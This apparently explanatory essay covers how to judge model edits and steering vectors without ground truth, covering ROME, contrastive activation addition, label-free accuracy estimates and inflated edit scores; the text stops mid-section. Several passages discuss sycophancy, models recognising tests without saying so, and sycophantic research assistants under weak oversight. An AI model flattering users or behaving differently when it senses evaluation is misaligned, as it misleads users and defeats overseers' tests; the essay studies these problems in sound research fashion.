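# How to tell whether a model edit or steering intervention worked when no ground truth exists

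## Edits, steering and three ways an answer can be missing

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word, and writes answers, code or essays by picking one fragment after another. The model gets most of its behaviour from training, which is slow and expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper ways to change a finished model. Model editing changes some of the numbers that make up the model, while steering leaves those numbers alone and adds something to the calculation as the model runs.

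Edits and steering are both interventions, and whoever makes one must then check whether it did what they intended. Normally they compare the model's answers with the correct ones. This requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the real state of affairs, which nobody has for some of the most important uses of these methods.

### Weights, layers and activations

A model is made up of numbers called weights, which are set during training and then stay the same from one conversation to the next. GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, has 1.5 billion of them. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers (46 in Google's Gemma 2 27B). Each layer uses its own weights to compute a contribution and adds it to the list. The list for one token at one layer is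 called an activation. Unlike weights, activations change with the text.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step from one layer to the next as

h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾

Here h⁽ˡ⁾ is the activation after layer l, a⁽ˡ⁾ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m⁽ˡ⁾ comes from the MLP, a small network that works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token. Since every layer adds to the activation, a person intervening on the model can add to it too.

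Whether such an addition has a sensible effect depends on how the model represents things. The researcher Peter Hase gave an example from image models in an interview with Filan, *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. If you train a simple classifier to distinguish a network's activations on pictures with stripes from those on pictures without, you often find a direction that measures how stripy a picture is. A model can hold more of these directions than it has neurons, but then they overlap a little, so adding one may disturb others.

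### How an edit works

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard editing procedure as changing a model's weights so that it gives a different output for a given prompt. The prompt usually expresses a fact with a subject, a relation and an object. In the example that Meng and colleagues use, the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is its location, and the edit changes the object from Seattle to Paris.

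Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one weight matrix W in a middle layer as a lookup table. A pattern that stands for the subject goes in (the key), and a pattern that carries facts about the subject comes out (the value). The editor computes the key k\* for "Space Needle" by averaging over short random texts that end in that name. Next comes a search for a value v\* that makes "Paris" the likely continuation, with a penalty if the model's idea of what sort of thing the Space Needle is begins to drift. The last step is a formula:

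Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

C, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia, summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Λ is proportional to the difference between v\* and the value the old matrix returned for the Space Needle's key. The new matrix returns v\* for that key and otherwise changes the table as little as possible. The edit then remains in place for every later conversation.

### How steering works

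Steering starts from two contrasting sets of prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built vectors for seven behaviours. One was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whatever the merits of what the user says. They took multiple-choice questions, appended the letter of the sycophantic answer, and recorded the activation at that letter. They did the same with the letter of the other answer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

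v = (mean h over sycophantic answers) − (mean h over the other answers)

While the model writes its reply, they add a multiple of v to the activation at one layer, for every token after the user's prompt:

h′ = h + αv

The size of α sets the strength of the steering, and its sign sets the direction. In one example, a user proposes eating nothing but dessert. With α = 2 at layer 13, the steered Llama 2 model called this a great idea, and with α = −2 it declined to recommend the diet. Removing the vector restores the original model.

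The vector v contains every average difference between the two sets of prompts, not just the intended concept. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, answer format and task framing among the unintended differences it can include. The strength α also has no natural unit. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) rescaled their vectors to length one and chose strengths of 2000 for one model and 200 for another, whose activations are smaller. Too large an α ruins the output, and one of their models kept repeating the same phrase about truth. Researchers therefore need some kind of score to choose α, before they can test whether the finished intervention worked.

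### What people claim when they say it worked

Saying that an intervention "worked" can mean three things: it changes the target behaviour, the change extends to cases not used to build the intervention, and other behaviour stays the same (specificity). Any of these can hold while another fails.

Common practice for edits already includes the separation. Meng and colleagues score the edited statement, a paraphrase of it, and an unrelated fact. Hase says in *Research Statement* that an edit should also carry over to the logical consequences of the new fact. For example, a model edited to treat vipers as vertebrates should also say that a viper has a brain.

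Averages can make steering look more reliable than it is, even on the target behaviour. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested vectors for 36 behaviours on a Llama 2 chat model, using seven ways of writing the contrasting prompts. All seven moved the model in the intended direction on average, but the vectors made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the individual test questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. For unseen cases, Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that vectors often carry over to new kinds of prompt, but that for several concepts a reasonable rewording was enough to stop them working.

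Specificity is the easiest of the three to overlook. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered a Llama 3 model away from agreement and then asked about both sides of each topic. Before steering, the model would agree that cats are better than dogs and, in a separate conversation, that dogs are better than cats. Its agreement on topics like this averaged 93%, and the steering vector cut that by 89%. But it also cut agreement with plainly correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14% from a baseline of 96%. A test that used only the false side ("the Earth is flat") would have missed this drop, because the model almost never agreed with the false side even before steering.

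Kelkar and colleagues got a more reassuring result on a different model. When they steered it with either of two vectors, its replies still contained the correct fact for all 16 factual claims they tried. But 16 is a small sample, and their AI grader looked for the correct fact anywhere in the reply, whereas Buchan counted whether the model said yes, so a steered model could pass one test and do badly on the other.

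### A vector against siding with mistaken users

For example, a steering vector meant to stop a model from siding with a user's mistaken opinion is hard to judge because we have to know whether the opinion is mistaken.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, define sycophancy using the user's claim c, the model's answer y, and the true answer y\*. The model agrees with the user whenever y = c. The agreement is genuine if c = y\* and sycophantic if c ≠ y\*. For example, if a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, it is easy to check that the claim is false, so a model that answers 5 is being sycophantic. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the prompt contained no user opinion, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

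With those labels, Vennemeyer and colleagues could separate genuine from sycophantic agreement, which Buchan's vector could not do. In the early layers of a Qwen model, the directions for the two behaviours were nearly identical (cosine similarity about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction). By layer 25 the similarity had dropped to about 0.07, and steering along one direction left the other behaviour almost unchanged. Part of the contrast with Buchan may come from the choice of layer, since Buchan steered at layer 8 of a different model. But Buchan also averaged over all kinds of agreement, while Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted each agreement by whether the user was right, which requires y\*. This suggests that ground truth matters for building a precise vector as well as for testing one.

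School arithmetic is an easy case because people can label it reliably. A hard case is one that people can't label reliably, though a model may still answer it without difficulty. Suppose the same user now describes two research plans and says that plan A will work better than plan B. The unsteered model agrees and the steered model disagrees. The vector may have removed some flattery, or it may have made the model contradict a user who was right.

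Asking experts does not settle the question, because they can do no better than chance at predicting research results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave specialists in language processing 45 pairs of research ideas from their own fields and asked which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five specialists judged each pair, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time. Individual answers matched the majority's 75.1% of the time, so the specialists agreed with each other far more than they agreed with the results. Even the best performer on each topic, picked with hindsight, reached only 60%. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on past results did better, scoring 64.4% on the same pairs, but that is still far too unreliable to stand in for ground truth. Judging two whole programmes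 of research is surely harder than these comparisons, which were between specific methods with numerical scores.

### Three ways for the answer to be missing

The question of which research plan is better does have an answer, because somebody could run both and see which did better. Wen and colleagues took their labels from published experiments that had done this. The answer is missing when the model gives its advice, but it could be obtained with time and money. It could then show whether a check that people had relied on in the meantime was right.

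Other questions have no answer to wait for. If an edit makes a model treat Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau as compatriots, nothing settles whether both should now be American or both Canadian, as Hase and colleagues point out. Further research would not help here; someone would have to decide what the edited model ought to say. Steering runs into a milder version of this. Kelkar and colleagues measured sycophancy on 300 philosophy questions, each with a user's stated opinion and two possible answers. Their score is

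log p(answer that matches the user) − log p(other answer)

The score is defined without a true answer, so it measures how far the model leans towards the user, whether or not the user is mistaken. This holds even if philosophical questions have right answers that people merely dispute, which would put them in the same category as the research plans.

In the remaining situation, the target is a state inside the model that nobody can observe directly. The usual example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers sometimes steer against it so that a model will behave in tests as it does in use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures it by counting how often the model mentions being tested and by asking the model afterwards. But a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized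 Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that asking later does not reveal whether the model recognised the test during its original answer. A steering vector that only stopped the model from mentioning tests could therefore score as well as one that removed the recognition.

### Why the problem comes up in scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise models on tasks that people cannot grade. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to Dario Amodei and co-authors, who in 2016 described it as the problem of making limited human oversight sufficient for training. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and co-authors defined it as the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Hase distinguishes work on editing, which assumes that people know what behaviour they want, from scalable oversight, which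 starts where they struggle to specify it. The vector against siding with mistaken users falls between the two, because anyone can state the behaviour they want from it but they can't recognise an instance of that behaviour on research plans.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) turn this situation into an experiment in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. The researcher has labelled easy examples and unlabelled hard ones, and must get truthful answers on the hard ones. One option is to train on the easy examples, which sometimes carries over to the hard ones. Canavan and colleagues held back true labels for the hard examples to score the methods, and they note that a real task beyond human ability would have no such labels.

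The research-plan example is close to a use AI developers already have in mind, letting models take over a growing part of AI safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) lists choosing between research directions among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They add that nobody can directly measure whether good behaviour has carried over to such a task without a way to evaluate the task itself. A sycophantic research assistant would endorse whichever plan its supervisor already favoured, and a supervisor whose judgement was no better than that of Wen and colleagues' specialists would have little chance of noticing.

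## What unlabelled answers can and cannot reveal

Suppose a developer asks a model to pick the better research plan in each of 1,000 pairs, both with and without the steering vector that discourages siding with mistaken users. Nobody knows which plan in each pair is better. The developer can collect two sets of answers, the model's confidence in each answer, and as many repeated samples as the budget allows. This data reveals little about accuracy, as a short calculation shows.

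### Why the sign of the change is missing

Let c be the share of answers that changed when the developer added the vector. On a two-option question, a changed answer has gone either from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Let p be the share of changes that went from wrong to right. These add cp to the model's accuracy, the other changes subtract c(1 − p), and unchanged answers make no difference. So

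change in accuracy = cp − c(1 − p) = c(2p − 1)

The developer can find c by comparing the two sets of answers, but p depends on the true answers. Since p could be anything from 0 to 1, the change in accuracy could be anything from −c to +c. If 200 of the 1,000 answers changed, c is 0.2, and two possible values of p give opposite verdicts:

| | p = 0.8 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 160 | 80 |
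| Right to wrong | 40 | 120 |
| Change in accuracy | +12 points | −4 points |

A more sophisticated statistic can't solve this problem. If the true label on every question were swapped, so that plan A was better wherever plan B had been and the reverse, every right answer would become wrong and every wrong answer right. Then p would become 1 − p, and the change in accuracy would become −c(2p − 1). The model's answers, confidence and activations would stay the same, so any calculation that uses only those would give the same result in both cases. If it correctly gave +12 points with the original labels, it would also give +12 with the swapped labels, when the true change is −12.

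Swapping every label also turns a model that was 80% accurate into one that was 20% accurate, which the developer may have good reason to rule out. Doing so may still not narrow the range of possible effects. If the unsteered model was right on 800 questions, the 200 changes could all be corrections or all be new mistakes, so the change in accuracy could still be anywhere from −20 to +20 points. If it was right on 900, it had only 100 wrong answers to correct, so at least 100 of the 200 changes must have made a right answer wrong, and the vector can't have raised accuracy overall. For a starting accuracy A, the gain is at most 2(1 − A) − c, but on hard cases A is also unknown.

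Comparing steered and unsteered answers without labels shows the most that accuracy could have changed. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that steering typically changed fewer than a few percent of answers, so accuracy could not have risen or fallen by more than that. If the model picks its answers partly at random, some of the changes are ordinary variation, which the developer can measure by running the unsteered model twice.

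With more than two options, an answer can also move from one wrong option to another. If q is the share of changes that went from right to wrong, the formula becomes

change in accuracy = c(p − q)

and the remaining changes, a share 1 − p − q, have no effect. The swap argument still works: on each changed question, exchange the old answer and the new one as candidates for the truth, and p and q trade places. Moves between wrong options can be common. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) studied corrections for models' preference for particular option letters. One correction made many wavering answers settle, but about two in five of those settled on a wrong option. Of the questions that ended up this way, two in five had been wrong under every ordering of the options beforehand.

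Experiments with known answers show that p is often close to 0.5. *ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) trained a very small model on an arithmetic puzzle and steered it with vectors meant to track correct reasoning. On 256 test problems, one vector corrected 5 answers and spoiled 4, while another corrected 3 and spoiled 7. Steering at more points in the reasoning changed more answers, mostly for the worse. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) measured whether models acknowledge a cue in their prompt, and also found cases where large gains came with similarly large losses. It therefore scores gains minus losses, which requires a label for every response.

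The value of p can also depend on the questions. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes steering a Gemma 3 model with a vector built to favour correct answers. The vector favoured whichever answer the model was already more likely to give, whether or not it was correct. If you tested it only on questions the model mostly gets right, you would think it promoted correct answers.

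### Where to spend expert labels

Experts can sometimes label a few of the hard questions, though this is expensive. To learn whether the vector helped, they should label only the questions whose answers changed, because the rest contribute exactly zero to the difference in accuracy with and without the vector.

Suppose they label 50 of the 200 changed answers, chosen at random, and find that a share p̂ went from wrong to right. The estimated change in accuracy is c(2p̂ − 1), with a standard error of

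2c √(p(1 − p)/50)

The standard error is 2.3 points if p is 0.8 and 2.8 points if p is 0.4. Both are about 13% smaller if the developer cares only about these 1,000 questions, since the 50 labels cover a quarter of the changed answers. A 95% margin is roughly twice the standard error, so 50 labels are easily enough to distinguish a gain of 12 points from no change, but not enough to reliably distinguish a loss of 4 points. With 100 labels, the margin falls below 4 points.

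If the experts instead labelled 50 questions from the whole 1,000, only about 10 would have changed answers, and the standard error would be about 5 points. Those labels would be more useful for estimating the model's overall accuracy, which is a different question.

All this assumes that the experts are right. The developer would learn almost nothing about p from the specialists whose majority vote did no better than chance on research ideas. Correcting for less severe errors requires knowing how often the labeller makes them.

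### Confidence as a substitute for labels

Several methods estimate accuracy without labels on the questions of interest. Each adds an assumption that rules out the swapped labels, so its estimate is reliable only to the extent that the assumption holds. This matters more after an intervention, because the intervention can change what the assumption describes.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a model's confidence to estimate its accuracy in a new setting. Their method, average thresholded confidence, starts with labelled examples from a familiar setting. If the model gets 80% of them right, the method sets a confidence threshold that 80% of them exceed. The estimated accuracy is the share of unlabelled examples in the new setting that exceed the same threshold.

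They tested the method on image and text classifiers. After standard recalibration, one version of the score gave estimates that were off by 0.8 points on average for naturally shifted ImageNet photographs. Errors were much larger when the new images came from subgroups absent from training, reaching about 18 points on one dataset, although the method was still more accurate than the competing methods there.

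Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work everywhere. Even with perfect knowledge of the labelled setting and the new inputs, a method can determine accuracy only if its assumptions fix how true labels relate to those inputs. In their example, the same data fits two kinds of shift, and the classifier's error rate differs between them, so any method that is right about one must be wrong about the other. Swapping the labels is an extreme case of the same problem.

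Their setup keeps the model fixed while the data changes. Steering changes the model, so a threshold set beforehand may no longer mean anything. Suppose a vector only strengthens whichever answer the model already prefers. If the model always gives its preferred answer, its answers and accuracy stay the same. But if the share of answers above the threshold rises from 65% to 85%, the method will estimate a gain of 20 points. We can at least reject any estimated change larger than c, the share of answers that changed.

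*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering reliably raises or lowers the confidence a model states. The steering applied only while the model rated its confidence, and the solutions came from a separate run, so stated confidence could change without any change in accuracy. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a Gemma 3 model declined to answer 66.5% of questions when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Some of that fall probably came from answering harder questions, so it doesn't show that steering made individual answers worse, but the extra confidence was clearly not a sign of higher accuracy.

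The developer could set a new threshold for the steered model using labelled easy cases. This corrects for a uniform rise in confidence, but the developer must still assume that confidence and correctness are related in the same way on the hard cases as on the easy ones. Even the direction of this relation can change. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher probability on the answer predicted correctness with reasoning off and error with reasoning on.

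Another option is to use the confidence of the model as it was before the change. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, did this for models that become overconfident in the later stages of training. They adjusted the later model's confidence to match the original's, using only questions where the two gave the same answer. For a Gemma 3 model, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 23.68% to 8.60%, slightly better than the 9.75% from a standard method that uses labels. They left out the disagreements because there the original model's confidence refers to a different answer. For a steered model, this would exclude the changed answers, which are the only ones that matter for c(2p − 1).

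### Agreement between repeated samples

The developer can ask the same question several times and count how often the answers match, instead of reading the model's confidence. This method, called self-consistency, often works. In *NoisyCoconut*, Jerge and Evans (2026) added random noise to models' activations and compared five runs per question. Error rates of 40–70% fell below 15% on the questions where all five runs agreed.

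Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, separate what agreement can establish from what it must assume. Let C be the reported confidence, S the chance that another sample gives the same answer, and Z equal 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Then

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|

The left side is the gap between confidence and accuracy. The first term on the right is the gap between confidence and self-consistency, which we can measure from unlabelled samples. The last term is the gap between self-consistency and correctness, which we need labels to measure. Zollo and his co-authors found that self-consistency tracked correctness across 36 combinations of models and datasets, but an intervention could widen that last gap without affecting the first term.

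Agreement between a model's answers can rise while its accuracy falls. If the model picks the right answer to a two-option question with probability r, two independent samples agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². This is 0.82 when r is 0.9 and also when r is 0.1. A vector that moves r from 0.6 to 0.1 therefore raises agreement from 0.52 to 0.82 while making the model wrong nine times out of ten. Taking more samples doesn't help, because the majority becomes even more likely to be wrong. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) similarly says that unlabelled agreement can't reveal how many questions there are where the most common answer is wrong, while a labelled sample measures this directly.

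When a model gets a question wrong, it often gives the same wrong answer repeatedly. Zhang (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured consistency on four sets of financial questions and found that 60% of wrong answers had a consistency of at least 0.8. In 77.7% of those cases, all the answers were the same mistake. Althoubi found that two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the model had reasoning on, in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Voting did not become less useful overall, because the models also made fewer mistakes with reasoning on.

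Agreement is more informative when a question has many possible wrong answers. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) shows that if the most popular wrong answer never receives more than 1/L of the probability that goes to wrong answers, any answer with a true share above 1/L must be correct. If errors always spread evenly over three wrong answers, L is 3 and a share above one third is enough. Two-option questions have only one wrong answer, so L is 1 and no level of agreement short of certainty guarantees that the answer is correct. Estimating L requires known correct answers. In the paper's chart-reading tests, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50 across models, so the required share was roughly 67–75%.

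They also trained a chart-reading model on its own majority answers, without any true labels, which broke this condition. In all five runs, agreement rose on chart types held out of training, while majority-vote accuracy fell by 10.4 to 27.2 points. A developer watching only agreement would have counted all five as successes. The experiment used broad training rather than a targeted edit, and tested only one model on artificial charts, but it is close to a worst case for using agreement as a check.

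*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that training on majority votes often recovers most of the benefit of training on true answers, because mistakes on different questions push the model in unrelated directions and cancel out. Flipping up to 30% of the true labels at random left the direction of the training update intact, but flipping the same share by a common rule destroyed it. A steering vector seems closer to the common rule, since it pushes the model in the same direction on every question. If it makes the model contradict users whether or not they are right, the model's mistakes will share a pattern and won't cancel.

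### Disagreement between models and panels of raters

A second model may catch mistakes that the first makes every time. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give one model's answer to another and measure how improbable its tokens are under the second model. They evaluate this measure with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the measure averaged 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. Results varied with the pair of models. With Qwen 7B as the second model, the measure detected OLMo 7B's mistakes on MMLU very well (0.90), but on a trivia test it was less useful for judging a small Llama model's answers than the Llama model's own uncertainty (0.69 against 0.80).

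The unsteered model is a poor choice for a second opinion. It will tend to assign low probability to the changed answers because they differ from its own, so the developer mostly measures c again. A model from another family avoids this problem, but its judgments may also be affected by changes in the steered model's style, or it may make the same mistakes as the steered model.

With three or more raters, patterns of agreement can reveal how accurate each rater is. The standard method is the Dawid–Skene model of 1979. It gives every rater a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix, for each answer they might give under each true answer. It then finds the tables and the hidden true answers that best explain the ratings, assuming that raters make their mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. A simple case shows why this works. Suppose three raters answer two-option questions,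 and rater i is right with probability aᵢ whichever option is true. Write eᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1. If raters i and j agree on a share gᵢⱼ of questions, then

2gᵢⱼ − 1 = eᵢeⱼ

If mᵢⱼ denotes the left side, then e₁² = m₁₂m₁₃/m₂₃. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 62% of questions, raters 1 and 3 on 56%, and raters 2 and 3 on 54%. Then e₁² is 0.36, and rater 1 is right either 80% or 20% of the time. The agreement rates again don't determine the sign of e₁, so Dawid–Skene needs a further assumption, usually that most raters beat chance, to choose between the two.

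Adding the steered and unsteered models to such a panel breaks the independence assumption, because they are nearly the same model. Suppose both are right 60% of the time and differ on 20% of questions, and an unrelated third rater is right 70% of the time. Then m₁₂ is 0.6, and m₁₃ and m₂₃ are both 0.08. The formula treats the related models' shared mistakes as independent agreement, so it estimates their accuracy at 89% and the third rater's at 55%, ranking the best rater last.

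Even unrelated models are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula turns this into the equivalent number of independent votes:

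9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

When all nine members of the panel agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same accuracy would be expected to be right 99.99% of the time. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, about 22 percentage points less than if the members had voted independently. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of such gaps across four datasets, even with access to the correct answers.

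Asking more questions won't necessarily fix a wrong model of the raters. *AGORA* (2026) proves that when quality varies continuously and Dawid–Skene sorts it into a few classes, part of the method's loss remains however many items are added. The basic version of Dawid–Skene also has no term for item difficulty, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes, so it can't distinguish an unreliable rater from one who happened to get difficult questions. A panel of models judging research plans could agree strongly and still be wrong, because every model might favour the more fashionable proposal.

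### Mixing a few labels with many unlabelled answers

The most promising approach is to combine a small number of labels with unlabelled data. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, collect the scores that several classifiers give each example. They treat these scores as a mixture of groups, one for each true class, and fit the mixture to all the examples together. The labelled examples show which class each group corresponds to, and the unlabelled ones help locate the boundaries between groups. The fitted mixture gives each unlabelled example a probability for every possible true label, and these probabilities can be used to estimate any classifier's accuracy.

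With 20, 50 or 100 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones, this method cut the error in performance estimates by a factor of 5.1 compared with using the labels alone, and by 2.4 compared with the next best method. The methods it beat included Dawid–Skene. The tests covered medical records, online comments, molecules and text classification, but none involved a steered model.

The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution. If experts label only changed answers, the developer should therefore fit the mixture to the changed answers alone, which leaves 150 unlabelled examples in the case above instead of 950. An intervention can also alter the groups. If the vector makes the model's scores depend mainly on whether the user stated an opinion, the data may divide most clearly between prompts with opinions and prompts without, and a handful of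 labels may not be enough to correct this. Using labelled arithmetic questions in place of labelled research plans would break the same-distribution assumption, and a good fit to the combined data would not reveal the problem.

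## How weight edits are scored, and which consequences nobody can label

Edits are easier to score than the steering vector for research plans because whoever makes an edit chooses the new answer in advance. If an editor changes the British Prime Minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the model should now answer "Rishi Sunak", and anyone can score that reply without knowing who really holds the office. The other facts that should change as a result are harder to score.

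### The usual scores, on one edit

The Prime Minister example comes from Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, who compared snapshots of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from April 2021 and April 2023 and turned the differences into edits. The usual scores would test this edit with questions like these:

| Score | Question for the edited model | Answer that counts as success |
|---|---|---|
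| Efficacy | The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is … | Rishi Sunak |
| Paraphrase, or generalization | Who heads the British government? | Rishi Sunak |
| Specificity, or locality | What is the capital of France? | Paris |
| Implied facts | Who is married to the British Prime Minister? | Akshata Murty (formerly Carrie Johnson) |

For efficacy and paraphrase, Meng and colleagues count an edit as a success when the new answer is the model's most probable output. On 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL scored 22.2% for efficacy before editing and 99.8% after ROME. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that many papers use a looser rule, under which the new answer only has to become more probable than the old one. A model could pass that test and still give a third answer.

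Specificity doesn't require ground truth either, because the editor can compare the model's answers before and after the edit. Only the last row of the table requires someone to work out what follows from the edit.

Zhong and colleagues did this by linking two to four Wikidata facts into a chain, changing at least one of them, and asking a question that depends on the whole chain. They kept only chains whose original facts GPT-J (6 billion parameters) could recall one by one. Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of these questions correctly. After editing with ROME, it recalled 88.3% of the edited facts but answered only 7.4% of the questions correctly. Prompting it to reason step by step raised its accuracy to 19.9%. The edited model mostly failed to combine the facts, since it could recall every fact in the chain separately for 84.6% of the questions. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model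 Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the two-step question separately.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a broader test called RippleEdits. For the Sunak edit, the questions would include where the Prime Minister was born, who governs the country that contains Manchester, and which office Sunak holds. The edit should also work when the question uses "UK" instead of "United Kingdom", and the country's capital should stay the same. RippleEdits also covers relations with several correct answers. For example, adding a sibling for the musician Prince shouldn't remove his existing ones.

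The tests included only edits that had succeeded on the original prompt and questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, so the failures can't be explained by the model lacking the related facts. Accuracy still averaged between 38% and 66%. It was at least 86.8% when the question used another name for the subject, but much lower for logical consequences of the edit. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, whose facts have more connections.

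Cohen and colleagues also read 200 wrong answers from GPT-2 after ROME edits. The model kept its old answer in only 27% of them. In 31% it declined to answer, and in the other 42% it gave a new wrong answer or unrelated text. A check for the old answer alone would have missed most of these failures.

### When the test supplies part of the answer

Even efficacy, the simplest score, can be badly inflated. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this inflation to teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training. A model normally generates each token based on the ones it has already generated. With teacher forcing, the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens, even if the model would have generated different ones.

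Suppose an edit is meant to make a model write "Rishi Sunak", with one token per word, but it fails and the model would write "Boris Johnson". The tester marks "Boris" wrong, then supplies "Rishi" and has the model predict the next token. Almost any model would now write "Sunak". The usual score is the share of matching tokens, so this failed edit gets 50%.

The usual procedure also reuses the prompt from the edit and cuts off the reply at the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues compared it with a more realistic one, in which the prompt included an instruction to answer the question, the model wrote its own reply and stopped by itself, and another language model judged whether the reply was correct. They took real questions that each model had originally got wrong and used edits to insert the right answers. The results for Llama 2 7B were:

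| Method | Usual score, one edit | Realistic score, one edit | Realistic score after 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers intact after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100.0% |

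FT-M is a form of ordinary further training, and MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. MEND uses a second network to compute the weight changes, while WISE and GRACE store new facts in added memory. The average score across three models fell from about 96% to 38.9%. Specificity can mislead on its own: after 1,000 edits, GRACE kept every unrelated answer intact, but almost none of the edits worked.

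Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the procedure at a time, using Llama 3 8B. ROME started at 98.5% and fell to 93.0% when they added the instruction to the prompt. Without teacher forcing, it scored 85.1%, and replacing token matching with a model judge brought it to 78.3%. Letting the model decide when to stop caused the largest drop, to 55.6%. Teacher forcing therefore accounted for only part of the inflation, at least for ROME.

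Some of that last drop may have little to do with the edited fact. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics, but had trouble stopping and repeated the name over and over. Another correctly said that April Fools' Day ends on April 1st, but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Both problems matter to a user, but only the second, which contradicts the inserted fact, is evidence that the model didn't learn it.

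### Testing for an answer that must be wrong

Liu and colleagues found a way to test some consequences without knowing the right answer. One of their example edits changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They asked the edited model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". Many completions would be acceptable, but "English" would contradict the edit.

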